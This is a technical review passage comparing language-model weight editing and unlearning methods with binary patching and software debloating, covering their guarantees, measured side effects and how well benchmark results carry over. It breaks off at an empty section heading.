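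MEMIT offers the same kind of protection as ROME. In each edited layer, it keeps the total squared shift over sampled keys small, but it does not guarantee a small shift for any particular key. Spreading the change across layers keeps each layer's share small, but an unrelated input now passes through six edited weight matrices.

### Keeping to directions that other facts don't use

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that aims to keep a layer's output exactly the same for a sample of keys, drawn from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Before adding the change D to the weights, the method multiplies it by a matrix P that removes every direction in which the sampled keys vary, so the edit becomes DP. For any sampled key k, Pk = 0, so DPk = 0 and the layer's output for k is unchanged, whatever D is.

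Suppose all the sampled keys were multiples of (1, 1). The only direction orthogonal to them is (1, −1), so the editor can edit k\* = (1, 0) by adding r(1, −1) to the table. This changes the output for k\* by r and leaves the output for (1, 1) unchanged. The output for (0.6, 0.8), which wasn't in the sample, changes by −0.2r. If the sample had also contained (1, 0) and (0, 1), no orthogonal direction would remain and the editor couldn't make any edit.

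Fang and colleagues note that, in practice, sampled keys rarely have directions with exactly zero variation, so they count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the keys extend along it, is at most 0.01. The proof assumes that Pk is zero, but with this cutoff it is only close to zero.

In *FisherEdit* (October 2026), Yang, Fu and colleagues examined what P does at its default setting in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Only a few dozen directions exceeded the cutoff, so P was almost the identity matrix and left nearly every edit unchanged. Switching P off barely changed the success of the edits or their effect on neighbouring facts. The term that mattered in AlphaEdit's formula was a separate penalty on the size of the change. A stricter cutoff protected neighbouring facts better but made the edits fail more often, because some of the removed directions also carried the information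 that identified the edited subject.

The theorem is correct, but it protects only keys along the few directions that P removes. Most of AlphaEdit's good results come from making small edits, and nobody has a comparable proof for those. Yang and colleagues offer a replacement. It estimates how much each weight matters to the model's predictions on 1,000 general-knowledge questions and penalises changes to the important ones. This method also protects inputs only on average, and only those that resemble the questions.

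### Unlearning by gradient ascent

The methods described so far replace an old answer with a new one. To remove a whole subject from a model, such as how to make pathogens more dangerous, unlearning methods usually start from a collection of text on that subject, because the editor has no list of keys or replacement values.

Ordinary training computes a loss for each text, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability. It also computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. Gradient ascent takes the step along the gradient, so the unwanted text becomes less likely. If the step size is η and the gradient on the unwanted text is g, the loss on any other text, with gradient h, changes by about η(g·h), which is the counterpart of the spill s. A small step leaves that loss unchanged only if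 h is at right angles to g, and gradient ascent by itself does not ensure this for any text.

Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. As the unwanted next token's probability p approaches zero, the loss keeps rising without limit, and the gradient on that token's score approaches its maximum size. Unlikelihood training avoids this by minimising −log(1 − p), whose gradient on the score is proportional to p and so shrinks as the token becomes less likely.

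Either method is normally combined with ordinary training on text that the model should still predict well. This training protects performance on that text to the extent that its loss outweighs the loss used for the edit, but it guarantees nothing. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such a combination as a baseline, with a few dozen toxic prompts and a set of harmless ones. When the baseline could change whole layers, it ruined the ability of all five models to predict ordinary text.

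### Unlearning by scrambling the representation

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the network's internal activations. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The editor supplies a "forget" collection of text about the unwanted subject and a "retain" collection of other text.

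*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives the exact form. Before training, the editor picks a random direction u and a length c. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce two errors at one chosen layer:

- on forget text, the squared distance between the activations and the fixed vector cu
- on retain text, the squared distance between the activations and those of the original model

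Only a few neighbouring feed-forward layers change, according to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025). Later layers then receive nearly the same meaningless vector for any question about the unwanted subject. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that this can lower scores on WMDP's biology questions with little loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

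The protected inputs are the retain texts. If the second error reached zero for one of them, and no layer after the chosen one had changed, the model's output on that text would be identical to the original's. In practice, training leaves some error, and the two goals conflict where the collections overlap. For example, a vaccine researcher's question may produce activations much like those of a question about weapons. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* criticises RMU for disturbing activations regardless of which features they carry. The calculation doesn't include texts that resemble neither collection.

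An edit can reduce both errors without removing the hazardous facts from the weights, just by stopping the rest of the network from using them. The difference matters once someone trains the model further.

### Repair as a linear programme

Some researchers have tried to give an edited network a guarantee closer to that of a verified patch. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) start with a list of inputs and a range of acceptable outputs for each. They then look for the smallest change to one layer that puts the output for every listed input within its range.

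For an ordinary network this is hard even when only one layer may change. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into zero. Changing a weight alters how strongly a unit responds and which inputs switch it on. This switching makes the outputs depend on the weights in a complicated way. The general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for solving every case.

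Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by giving the network two copies of its weights. The first copy determines which units are on for a given input, and the second uses those settings to calculate the output. While the copies are identical, the network behaves exactly as before. The repair changes one layer of the second copy only, so every unit still switches at the same point. For any fixed input, the output is then a linear function of the changes, and meeting all the requirements becomes a linear programme, the problem of minimising a quantity subject to linear inequalities. Standard software can solve such a problem or prove that it has no solution.

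Their small example has one input, x, and outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair should bring the first output between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. Four weights may change, by Δ₁ to Δ₄:

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0

The solution with the smallest total change is Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ ≈ 1.13, with the other two weights unchanged. The outputs become exactly −0.8 and −0.2.

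The specification covered two inputs, but the repair changes the output for every x above 0 up to 2, the end of the example's range. Up to x = 1, the output changes from −x to −1.6x. Beyond that, it changes from a constant −1 to about 0.53x − 1. The repaired output therefore jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at x = 1, which a normal ReLU network can't do because its output is continuous. "Smallest" refers to the change in the weights, and a small change there can still alter the outputs for inputs outside the specification.

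The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. A ReLU network's input space divides into regions within which the output is linear. If the outputs at the corners of a region lie in an acceptable range, every output inside does too. An editor can therefore require correct behaviour along a whole line of inputs, or across a flat slice, by listing the corners. The number of regions grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, and Sotoudeh and Thakur went no further than two dimensions.

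### What provable repair changed elsewhere

Every repair they found met its specification in full, as the theorem requires. They then measured accuracy on inputs outside it.

| Network | Weights | Specification | Loss on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, for photographs | 727,626 | 100 to 752 photographs that networks often get wrong | 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points |
| Classifier of handwritten digits | 88,010 | 10 to 100 lines, each from a clear digit to a foggy one | 1.3 to 5.9 points |
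| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,350 | 10 flat slices containing unsafe advice | none of 5,466 points |

The SqueezeNet figures are for the layer whose repair reduced accuracy on other photographs the least, and repairing early layers could reduce it much more. With all 752 photographs, the solver found a repair in seven of ten layers, proved that two had none, and ran out of time on the remaining one. Fine-tuning the same network until it got every listed photograph right reduced accuracy on other photographs by 8 to 15 points, so looking for the smallest change did help.

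The aircraft result is the best of the three. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit on its loss is about 0.055% for inputs from the same source. However, the repaired network still gave unsafe advice at 290 of another 5,466 points, all outside the ten slices. Fine-tuning left 216 unsafe points but made the advice wrong at 650 points where it had been correct.

### From 700,000 weights to three billion

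The repaired network needs two sets of weights and special software to run them, which makes it awkward to deploy. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, developed a version that returns a network of the original design. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024), Tao and Thakur edited image classifiers and BERT, an older language model used here to judge whether a text is positive or negative, to keep small disturbances to an input from changing the answer. Tao and Thakur have since edited the modern language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3, but the constraints in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) apply to the network's gradients, meaning how its output responds to small changes, and don't specify what the output should be.

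*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repaired one 768-by-768 weight matrix near the end of BERT and of a smaller relative, DistilBERT. Both models misjudged sentences that an attacker had reworded. The goal was to correct the output on 47 to 108 of these sentences and keep it correct on 200 or 800 ordinary ones. The solver works with an approximation because a nonlinear function follows the matrix, so Hsu and colleagues checked the finished network directly. It got every sentence in both groups right.

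On ordinary text that was on neither list, accuracy fell from 98–99% to 84–93%. Without any protected list, it fell to near zero. A guarantee over listed inputs depends almost entirely on the list, and 800 sentences can't represent everything a model may read.

FORGE, from the same group in October 2026, extends repair to text-generating language models with up to 3 billion weights. It edits the last table of weights, which turns the final list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Nothing nonlinear comes after this table, so the difference between two tokens' scores is exactly linear in its weights and the solver needs no approximation.

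The hard part is turning "this sentence is toxic" into inequalities. An automatic classifier scores the sentence as it grows, and the program notes where the score first passes a threshold. It removes nearby tokens one at a time to find the one most responsible, then tries the model's 30 highest-ranked candidates at that position and sorts them into toxic and acceptable. The solver must make the best acceptable token outscore the leading toxic ones by a set margin, while preserving the model's top-ranked token at listed positions in harmless text about subjects such as weather and geography. The model then generates the sentence again, and the program undoes the edit if the sentence has become more toxic.

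The certificate covers the model's preference between listed tokens at listed positions, and only when the preceding text is identical. On 1,886 new prompts, average toxicity fell by 71% to 90%, depending on the model, so the repair carried over to many sentences outside the guarantee but not all. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6% to 20%, even though the models kept their first-choice token at every protected position.

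A model with three billion weights is about four thousand times the size of SqueezeNet, though still small for a language model. The proofs' coverage has grown much less. Hsu and colleagues solve several hundred inequalities at a time and restrict each change to a narrow family of directions. They keep the rest of the model fixed and don't need to understand it.

### Editing a component that the network already has

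All these methods compute a change from examples of what the model should do. An editor who knew which part of the weights performed the unwanted job could change that part instead. VPD, the method behind the component edit by Bushnaq and colleagues, is meant to find such parts. *Paper Summary*, published by Goodfire, the interpretability company that developed VPD, reports that the method split all 24 tables of the company's small language model into about 10,000 components.

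Each component is a rank-one matrix like ROME's edit, a column u multiplied by a row v. The row determines which keys the component responds to, and the column is what it adds to the output when it responds. The components of each table must add up to the original table, and each should be needed on as few prompts as possible. A second network learns to predict which components the model needs for each prompt. During training, the program searches for combinations of components predicted to be unneeded whose removal would change the model's behaviour, and it uses the ones it finds to improve the division.

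One component responded to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":(" or the equals sign in "=)". The researchers rewrote its output so that it directly raised the score of the letter o, and the model then predicted a shocked face, ":o", after any pair of eyes. The edit itself took no training, although finding the components had taken a lot of it. Goodfire reports that the edit's unintended effects were only slightly larger than those of fine-tuning, and that this was the first editing method the researchers tried.

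Replacing the column u with a new column u′ shifts the output for a key k by (u′ − u)(v·k), so the edit leaves that output exactly the same only if v·k = 0. Here v comes from how the network itself divides up its computation, whereas ROME calculates its row from an average key and a sample of Wikipedia. If that division has been identified accurately, v should respond to emoticon eyes and to little else.

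The training only partly supports that hope. It tests whether the model still works when an unneeded component is removed, so an edit that deletes a component stays close to what was tested. The emoticon edit instead replaced the component's output with a new one. A faint response to an ordinary colon may have been harmless when the component added its old column, but the same response now nudges the model towards the letter o. The editor has to run the model to find out how often that matters.

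## Controlled tests of patched and reduced programs

People who edit binaries also have to run the edited program, because proofs usually cover only a few functions at a time. In controlled tests, repairs have worked far more often than debloating. A repair should remove a flaw and keep every feature, while debloating should remove unwanted features or unused code and keep the rest.

### Putting a function back without changing it

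The main danger of recompiling a decompiled function is that the compiler may rearrange its variables. SCRIBE, the tool from Dai and colleagues, addresses this. In one hashing routine, ordinary recompilation scattered the parts of a 64-byte record in memory, so the next function received only the first four bytes correctly.

SCRIBE reads the position of each variable from the original binary and makes the compiler use the same position. Only variables that the compiler adds get new positions. SCRIBE also stores every true-or-false value in one byte, because a larger value could overlap the variable next to it.

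To measure side effects, Dai and colleagues tested tens of thousands of functions from basic Linux commands and from programs written for a DARPA contest. They decompiled and recompiled one function at a time without repairing anything, put it back and ran all of the program's tests. Nothing was supposed to change, so any new failure was a side effect of the method.

With the Hex-Rays decompiler, 66.2% of functions worked after corrections to their syntax. Another 17.9% compiled but failed tests, and the remaining 15.9% didn't compile. SCRIBE's remaining corrections fixed 80.9% of the functions that had failed tests, which raised the total that worked to 80.7% and left 3.4% that compiled but behaved wrongly. This last group is the most dangerous, because an editor sees a compiler error at once but may miss a wrong result. Some of these functions return a value in two registers, but the decompiler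 detects only one, so half of the value is lost. With another decompiler, Ghidra, the total that worked was only 46.5%.

### Fourteen real flaws and 18 people

Dai and colleagues then searched two collections of Linux tools for published flaws and found 14 with a public exploit that they could reproduce. They repaired 13, and the one failure involved a rare problem with a function pointer. They counted a repair as successful if the exploit no longer worked and the program still passed all its existing tests, which covered some unrelated behaviour. They acknowledge that such tests may miss some behaviour and suggest adding a tool such as VeriBin.

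In the user study, 18 people each tried to repair three of those 13 flaws, once with SCRIBE and once without. They had 30 minutes per attempt and received the developers' source-code repair, the decompiled function and scripts to rebuild and test the program. All 54 attempts with SCRIBE passed the test, compared with two of 54 (3.7%) without it. Dai and colleagues also gave the same materials to three language models, which succeeded in all 27 attempts with SCRIBE and none of 27 without it.

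Without SCRIBE, people and models usually began with a correct repair, but they abandoned it for worse ones when the tests failed because recompilation had damaged something else. None of the 18 people managed even the easiest task, changing one variable's name, without SCRIBE. Most of the difficulty therefore came from side effects of recompilation.

Dai and colleagues chose tasks that SCRIBE had already handled, so the 100% figure is little evidence of how often it works on a new flaw. The participants also didn't have to find the flaw or think of a repair.

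### Transplanting a repair into a device's software

Match & Mend, a tool from Jänich and colleagues, copies repaired machine code from a newer build of an open-source library into the old library on a device. They first tested it on MAGMA, a benchmark of open-source libraries with known flaws and built-in checks that detect when an input triggers a flaw. They selected 14 flaws, each confined to a single function, and compiled every vulnerable library at three optimization levels. The repaired code always came from a build at the middle level.

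A repair counted as successful if the known exploit no longer set off the alarm and the library passed the same tests as before. Tests that had failed because of the flaw didn't count against the repair. Match & Mend succeeded in 32 of the 42 builds, or 76%. It repaired nine flaws at all three levels, three at only one or two, and two at none.

In four of the ten failures, differences in optimization led Match & Mend to pair the wrong pieces of the old and new code. The other six came from the two flaws whose repairs failed at every level. Both were in LibTIFF, an image library, where the repaired code passed data through the stack (the memory a function uses for its temporary values). The tool couldn't connect the new code properly because it couldn't trace that data back to its source.

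The second test used the software from 30 devices made by four manufacturers. Match & Mend patched 126 of 131 vulnerable libraries, or 96%, and all 126 passed their functional tests. In the other five cases, the analysis software failed to map the library's control flow, so the tool couldn't apply a patch. These failures are fairly harmless because the user knows about them.

The 96% is less impressive than the 76%, though, because Jänich and colleagues had no exploits for the device libraries. They could confirm that the tool had inserted a patch and that the library still worked, but they couldn't check directly that the flaw was gone. The 131 cases also cover only six flaws, and 90 of the cases involve three flaws in zlib, a compression library. For one flaw in libpcap, which captures network traffic, the tool succeeded in three of seven cases. Where a library had no usable tests, the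 researchers wrote their own for the affected functions. Tests of a library's standard version may also miss anything a manufacturer added to its own copy.

### Rewriting the whole file

SCRIBE and Match & Mend leave most of a program's bytes unchanged, but many other tools process the whole binary and write out a new one. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of x86-64 Binary Rewriters* (Schulte, Brown and Folts, 2022) compared ten rewriting tools on 3,344 binaries. The binaries came from 34 real programs and a trivial one, built with different compilers, compiler settings and operating systems.

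In the first task, each tool rewrote a binary without changing what it did. The researchers then ran the result briefly, for example by having it print its help text. In the second task, each tool added monitoring code throughout the program, and the program had to run and report to the monitoring software.

| Tool | Worked after a rewrite with no change | Worked with monitoring code added |
|---|---|---|
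| Zipr | 100% | 48.1% |
| ddisasm | 85.9% | 70.2% |
| e9patch | 78.3% | 36.2% |
| The other seven | 0.9% to 33.9% | 0% to 7.6% |

Some of the zeros in the last row are due to poor compatibility with the monitoring software, but Schulte and colleagues also give a more general reason why the first task is easier. A rewriting tool has to determine which numbers in a binary are addresses. If it treats an address as an ordinary number, the address still points to the right place as long as nothing moves. Once the tool inserts code, the same error sends the program to the wrong place.

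Checking that a program prints its help text is also a weak test. Schulte and colleagues ran the complete test suites for three server programs. They report that 258 of the 395 rewritten binaries that passed the brief run also passed the full suite (65%), but their counts for individual tools add up to 380 of 526 (72%). By either count, more than a quarter of the binaries that passed the brief run failed the full suite, although a few of the original builds failed too. When ddisasm rewrote the web server lighttpd, all 30 builds passed the brief run and none passed the full suite. All 60 of the tool's builds of nginx, another web server, passed the full suite.

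The versions patched with e9patch matched the untouched originals in the results for all three servers. E9patch puts new code outside the original program and uses jumps to divert execution there, so it doesn't need to work out which numbers are addresses. This makes it good for adding code but poor for removing or replacing it.

A small decision tree built on simple features of the binary predicted with 80% to 99% accuracy, depending on the tool, whether a tool would succeed with the monitoring task. The most useful features were whether the binary still contained its symbol names, whether it could run at any address in memory, and which standard sections it contained. Zipr succeeded with the monitoring task on 52.7% of binaries from the GCC compiler and 23.8% of those from Intel's compiler, which mixes data into the code.

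An editor can therefore check quickly whether a binary suits a given tool. Commercial binaries usually lack the extra information many of the tools need. Schulte and colleagues add that the developers of the two best tools, ddisasm and Zipr, responded to failures found during the study, so both probably do worse on other programs.

### A contest that charged for side effects

In most of these tests a patched program either passes or fails. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge also penalised partial damage. In the final, in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven systems working without human help looked for flaws in binaries, attacked their opponents' copies and patched their own.

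A system's score for each program in each round was the product of its availability, security and evaluation scores, as *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) explains. Availability measured whether the program still worked properly, security measured whether it withstood attack, and evaluation measured whether the system had proved a flaw in its opponents' copies. The contest document *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* defines availability as a combination of retained functions and performance. The official results page, *Scores as of this round*, lists memory use and running time against a baseline. The organisers needed to penalise lost availability because a team could otherwise make a program safe by disabling it, as *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) points out. A 2015 qualifying round had similar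 penalties, according to Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015).

The score was a product of availability, which could be at most 1, and two other factors, which ranged from 1 to 2. The maximum score was 400, so the product must have been multiplied by 100. If an opponent could exploit a program, a perfect patch would raise security from 1 to 2 and double the score, but the gain would disappear if the patch also halved availability. If no opponent had a working attack, security was already 2, and any slowdown from a patch only lowered the score. Installing a patch also reduced availability by taking the program offline for a while.

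Leaving a known flaw unpatched could therefore be the better choice. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* cites the contest as an example of how a single score can encourage poor security choices. Many operators outside a contest face a similar choice, because a patch that stops a factory costs money immediately and an attack may never come.

According to the blogger fuzyll in *the only winning move*, the final's security score depended entirely on attacks by other teams and didn't measure whether a patch had fixed the flaw that the organisers had planted. A patch could therefore earn full marks by blocking only the attacks that six opponents tried. The successor contest, the subject of *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), ran from 2023 to 2025 and used open-source software, so it doesn't provide newer figures for patching binaries.

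### Removing features on purpose

Debloating is the closest thing in ordinary software to removing a capability from a neural network. Some debloating tools remove library functions that a program never calls. Others remove working features that a particular user doesn't want, such as support for an obsolete file format. The user typically tells such a tool what to keep by supplying sample commands or test cases.

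Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023), in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, tried ten tools on 20 programs. Ten of the programs were simple commands for jobs such as sorting lines or compressing files. The other ten were of medium or high complexity, including web servers and the image editor ImageMagick. In 15 of the 200 attempts, the tool didn't support the program.

In 85 of 200 attempts (42.5%), the reduced program could still perform the functions it was supposed to keep. The rate was 63% for the simple programs and 22% for the others. Many debloating papers rely on the same ten simple programs, which helps explain why the tools looked better in earlier studies.

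Brown and colleagues then ran DIFFER, their differential testing tool, on each reduced program for up to 12 hours. The original and reduced programs should behave the same when running the remaining features and differently when running the removed ones.

They tested 90 programs, apparently the 85 that had passed plus five that one tool, CHISEL, had returned unmodified. DIFFER found errors or crashes in 25. Of the other 65, 39 still contained features that the tool should have removed. That left 26, or 13% of the original 200 attempts. Incomplete removal therefore accounts for more of the fall from 42.5% to 13% than damage does. A functional test can't detect incomplete removal, because a program that has lost nothing will pass.

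### Source code, binaries and unused code

Adding up the results by type of tool shows where the 26 successes came from.

| What the tools do | Tools | Attempts | Passed functional test | Also passed differential test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete features from source code | 2 | 40 | 19 | 1 |
| Start from source code, fix some settings and let the compiler drop the rest | 3 | 60 | 27 | 5 |
| Remove features from a binary | 3 | 60 | 16 | 0 |
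| Remove unused library functions | 2 | 40 | 23 | 20 |

Tools that removed features from source code passed the functional test in 46% of attempts, compared with 27% for tools that worked on binaries. Source code helps because a compiler can catch some mistakes in the edits and the source still shows what each variable is for. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the compiler-based tools only had to preserve a single command, whereas the others had to preserve several features.

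But the type of code removed mattered more than whether the tool had the source code. The two tools in the last row also edit compiled code, and they produced 20 of the 26 sound results (Brown, 2024). They look for library functions that no path in the program can reach. If this analysis is right, removing those functions can't change how the program handles any input or take away anything it could do.

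Six of 160 attempts to remove a working feature succeeded (just under 4%), and five of those six involved simple programs. Brown and colleagues print the total as 180, but 200 attempts minus the 40 in the last row leaves 160. They had built two of the ten tools, and neither produced a sound program.

Removing a feature is difficult partly because features share code. The person removing it also has to decide what the program should do when someone requests the missing feature. Ideally, the program prints an error message and stops. If a tool only cuts the code out, execution may continue into whatever code follows. Of the tools Brown and colleagues surveyed, they found that only CARVE can insert replacement code at the cut, and developers have to write that code by hand.

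### Overfitting to the sample inputs

A tool that uses sample runs to decide what code to keep has no evidence about anything the samples left out. CHISEL deletes pieces of source code, recompiles the program and runs the tests. If the tests pass, it treats the deleted piece as unnecessary. Other researchers had reported that programs reduced in this way lost some known vulnerabilities, but Brown and colleagues cite a later study in which other, historical vulnerabilities came back. They can come back because a security patch often adds a check that no normal input triggers, so a tool guided by normal inputs deletes the check as unnecessary.

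In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) reduced 11 programs by hand to measure the problem without relying on more tests. For each program, they chose a feature to keep, such as decompressing files with gzip. Two of the researchers independently marked the source code that the feature needed, including the code that handles errors. They agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

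They then compared these versions with the output of automatic tools. The figures are averages over the programs each tool could process. For the first four tools the unit is lines of code, and for the last three it is whole functions.

| Tool | Guided by | Needed code removed | Unneeded code kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHISEL | sample runs | 73% | 10% |
| Blade | sample runs | 71% | 9% |
| Cov | sample runs | 55% | 24% |
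| CovA | sample runs and analysis of related code | 29% | 57% |
| Trimmer | analysis of the code | 6% | 66% |
| LMCAS | analysis of the code | 5% | 85% |
| OCCAM | analysis of the code | 0% | 80% |

None of the seven tools did well on both measures. Those guided by sample runs removed most of what they should have, but also much that the program needed. Tools that analysed the code kept nearly everything the program needed, along with most of the code they should have removed. Bilal and colleagues tested an eighth tool, RAZOR, which edits binaries, but couldn't match its output to the source closely enough to calculate percentages.

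A program can lose most of its necessary lines and still pass the sample tests because much of that code handles rare situations. For example, Cov removed the error message that mkdir, the command for creating a directory, prints when the operating system refuses the request. If the tests always ran on a healthy machine with free disk space, Cov would have removed that code whatever inputs they used. Blade removed a sorting program's locks, which stop two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) from changing the same list at once. A program without these locks can work for a long time before it happens to fail.

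While debloating the file-deletion command rm, Blade deleted a check that skips the directory entries "." and "..", which refer to the current directory and the one above it. When Blade ran the tests to see whether the check mattered, the altered command deleted the system's directory of programs, and the process crashed.

Removing only part of a feature can also be harmful. CovA reduced gzip to decompression but left some of the compression code behind. A user who tried to compress a file with this version would lose the original and get no compressed copy.

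WARP's loss of accuracy on text outside its lists showed that weight editing has the same problem with samples. Unlike weight editing, debloating tools can instead follow the program's structure to find code that the samples missed. The results for Trimmer, LMCAS and OCCAM show how much unwanted code this method leaves in place.

### How far benchmark results carry over

Researchers usually test repairs on flaws that have already been found, understood and fixed. Dai and colleagues needed a public exploit for every flaw, and Jänich and colleagues needed a repaired version of the library. These requirements let researchers check whether an edit worked, but they also remove the hardest part of the job. They favour flaws in popular open-source programs with good tests, while an abandoned factory controller may have none of these advantages.

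The samples are also small. Even if the 14 flaws in the SCRIBE test had been chosen at random, 13 successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%. The MAGMA test has 42 builds but only 14 flaws, and the three builds of a flaw often succeed or fail together.

Known flaws are a poor test of debloating, even in principle, because applying an existing patch is normally simpler and safer than removing a feature, as Brown and colleagues point out. The stronger argument for debloating is that it might remove unknown flaws, but nobody can check whether the deleted code contained any. Brown and colleagues therefore measured how much useful material the reduced program offered an attacker assembling an exploit from existing code, rather than counting removed vulnerabilities. They found little consistent improvement. Most reduced programs did have a different layout, so an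 exploit of this kind written for the original would no longer work.

Failures on a benchmark predict a tool's results on new programs better than successes do. A tool that damages a simple, well-known program with a complete test suite is unlikely to be safe on an obscure one. A success mostly justifies trying the tool. Before attempting the repair, the editor can then repeat Dai and colleagues' first experiment on the new program by putting the relevant function back unchanged and running every available test. If that version fails, the method is at fault.

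## Controlled tests of damage to untouched behaviour in edited language models

Many programs come with a test suite, but nobody has a complete list of what a language model should be able to do. Researchers who edit facts in a model usually rely on three standard tests, none of which measures the model's general abilities. Some edited models have passed all three after losing most of those abilities.

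### The three standard tests

Suppose someone edits a language model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. The test of edit success repeats the prompt used for the edit, which the model should now complete with "Paris". The paraphrase test rewords that prompt. The locality test uses a prompt whose answer should stay the same, typically one about another landmark in Seattle. CounterFact, a common benchmark, provides such prompts for thousands of invented changes to facts.

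Researchers score these tests in different ways. Yang and colleagues, who developed FisherEdit, count an edit as successful if the model rates the new answer as more likely than the old one. After an edit that moves one Seattle landmark to Paris, the model passes their locality test if it still rates Seattle as more likely than Paris for another Seattle landmark. A model could therefore pass while answering "Portland" or writing gibberish.

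*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which the edited model has to predict the exact tokens of the new answer and keep its old predictions on unrelated prompts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) lets the model write freely and checks whether the text contains the right answer. One of the models in that paper scored only 17.7% on locality before any edit, because it often couldn't recall the neighbouring facts. A locality score therefore means little without the scoring rule and the pre-edit score.

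All these tests check what a model answers from memory alone. Many deployed models also receive documents from a search, and these can contradict the model's memory. An edit could change which of the two the model follows, even for facts that nobody edited, and the standard tests wouldn't detect it.

### Which document the model follows

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights, and then examined 174 facts about subjects that none of the edits mentioned. The unedited model had answered all 174 correctly and confidently in three prompt formats.

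For each fact, Anand placed a short passage before the question. One version agreed with the model's original answer. The others gave a different answer, as a genuine update, as a plain false claim or as a false claim that cited some unsupported authority. When the passage and the remembered answer disagreed, he calculated a margin:

A = log P(answer in the passage) − log P(remembered answer)

A large positive margin means that the model strongly favours the passage over its memory, and a large negative one means the reverse. Anand used the same questions, passages and answers before and after the edits.

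His cleanest result came from a cautious setting of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. After 1,000 edits, the model's MMLU score was still 0.6275, but the standard deviation of the margins for plain false claims had shrunk by 36%, so the model's response depended less on the particular fact.

Smaller margins aren't necessarily harmful. A deployed system can decline to answer when the margin is small, which works as long as the large margins belong to correct decisions. To test whether they do, Anand ranked the decisions from most to least confident and calculated the error rate among those above each cutoff. Plotting this error rate against the share of questions answered gives a risk-coverage curve. The area under the curve is small if the mistakes are concentrated among the least confident decisions.

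If one of four decisions is wrong and it is the least confident, the error rates for the most confident one, two, three and four decisions are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 0.06. If the wrong decision is the most confident, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.52. Accuracy is 75% in both cases. Halving every margin would not change the order of the decisions, so the area (the average error rate) would stay the same.

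The cautious LoRA edits raised the area by 0.107, compared with 0.005 for random changes of the same size in the same layers. Among the most confident quarter of decisions, which are the answers a careful system would still give, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, far more than the overall error rate did.

### Checking for general damage

An edited model might handle documents badly only because it has become worse at everything. To check, Anand added random noise to the weights at five strengths and compared the resulting models with the edited ones.

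| Change to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Noise of the same size as the LoRA edits | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| Strongest noise | 0.3725 | 25.97 | 0.088 |
| Cautious LoRA, 1,000 edits | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT, 1,000 edits | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.102 |

The strongest noise lowered MMLU scores far more than either editing method did, but it raised the area less. Anand concludes that editing causes a specific harm beyond general damage.

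MEMIT provides better evidence for this than LoRA does. The LoRA edits nearly tripled perplexity, and noise that raised perplexity almost as much increased the area about four fifths as much as the edits did. MEMIT raised perplexity only slightly, but it reduced the spread of margins by 38%. Noise that did slightly more damage than MEMIT, measured by both MMLU and perplexity, left the spread almost unchanged.

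The identical MMLU scores are also less precise than their four decimal places imply. All of Anand's MMLU scores are multiples of 0.0025, which suggests a sample of 400 questions. A real loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed in a sample that small.

Anand discarded one of his results after running a further control. An aggressive LoRA setting had roughly halved the spread of margins after 100 edits. Training on the same facts with their new answers shuffled had nearly the same effect, so the fine-tuning itself was responsible, regardless of the edits' content.

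The two methods in the table shifted the typical margin in opposite directions. After the LoRA edits, the model tended to answer from memory, while after MEMIT it followed passages slightly more often. A test that measured only how often the model follows a passage could make either change look like an improvement, depending on whether the passages were true.

No single layer accounted for MEMIT's effect. Anand saved the changes to the five weight tables that MEMIT had edited and added them back to the original model in different combinations. Each change alone left the spread within about 3% of its original value, but all five together reduced it by 38%. MEMIT's algebra limits the disturbance in one layer at a time, so it doesn't prevent a combined effect like this.

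### Answering from search results

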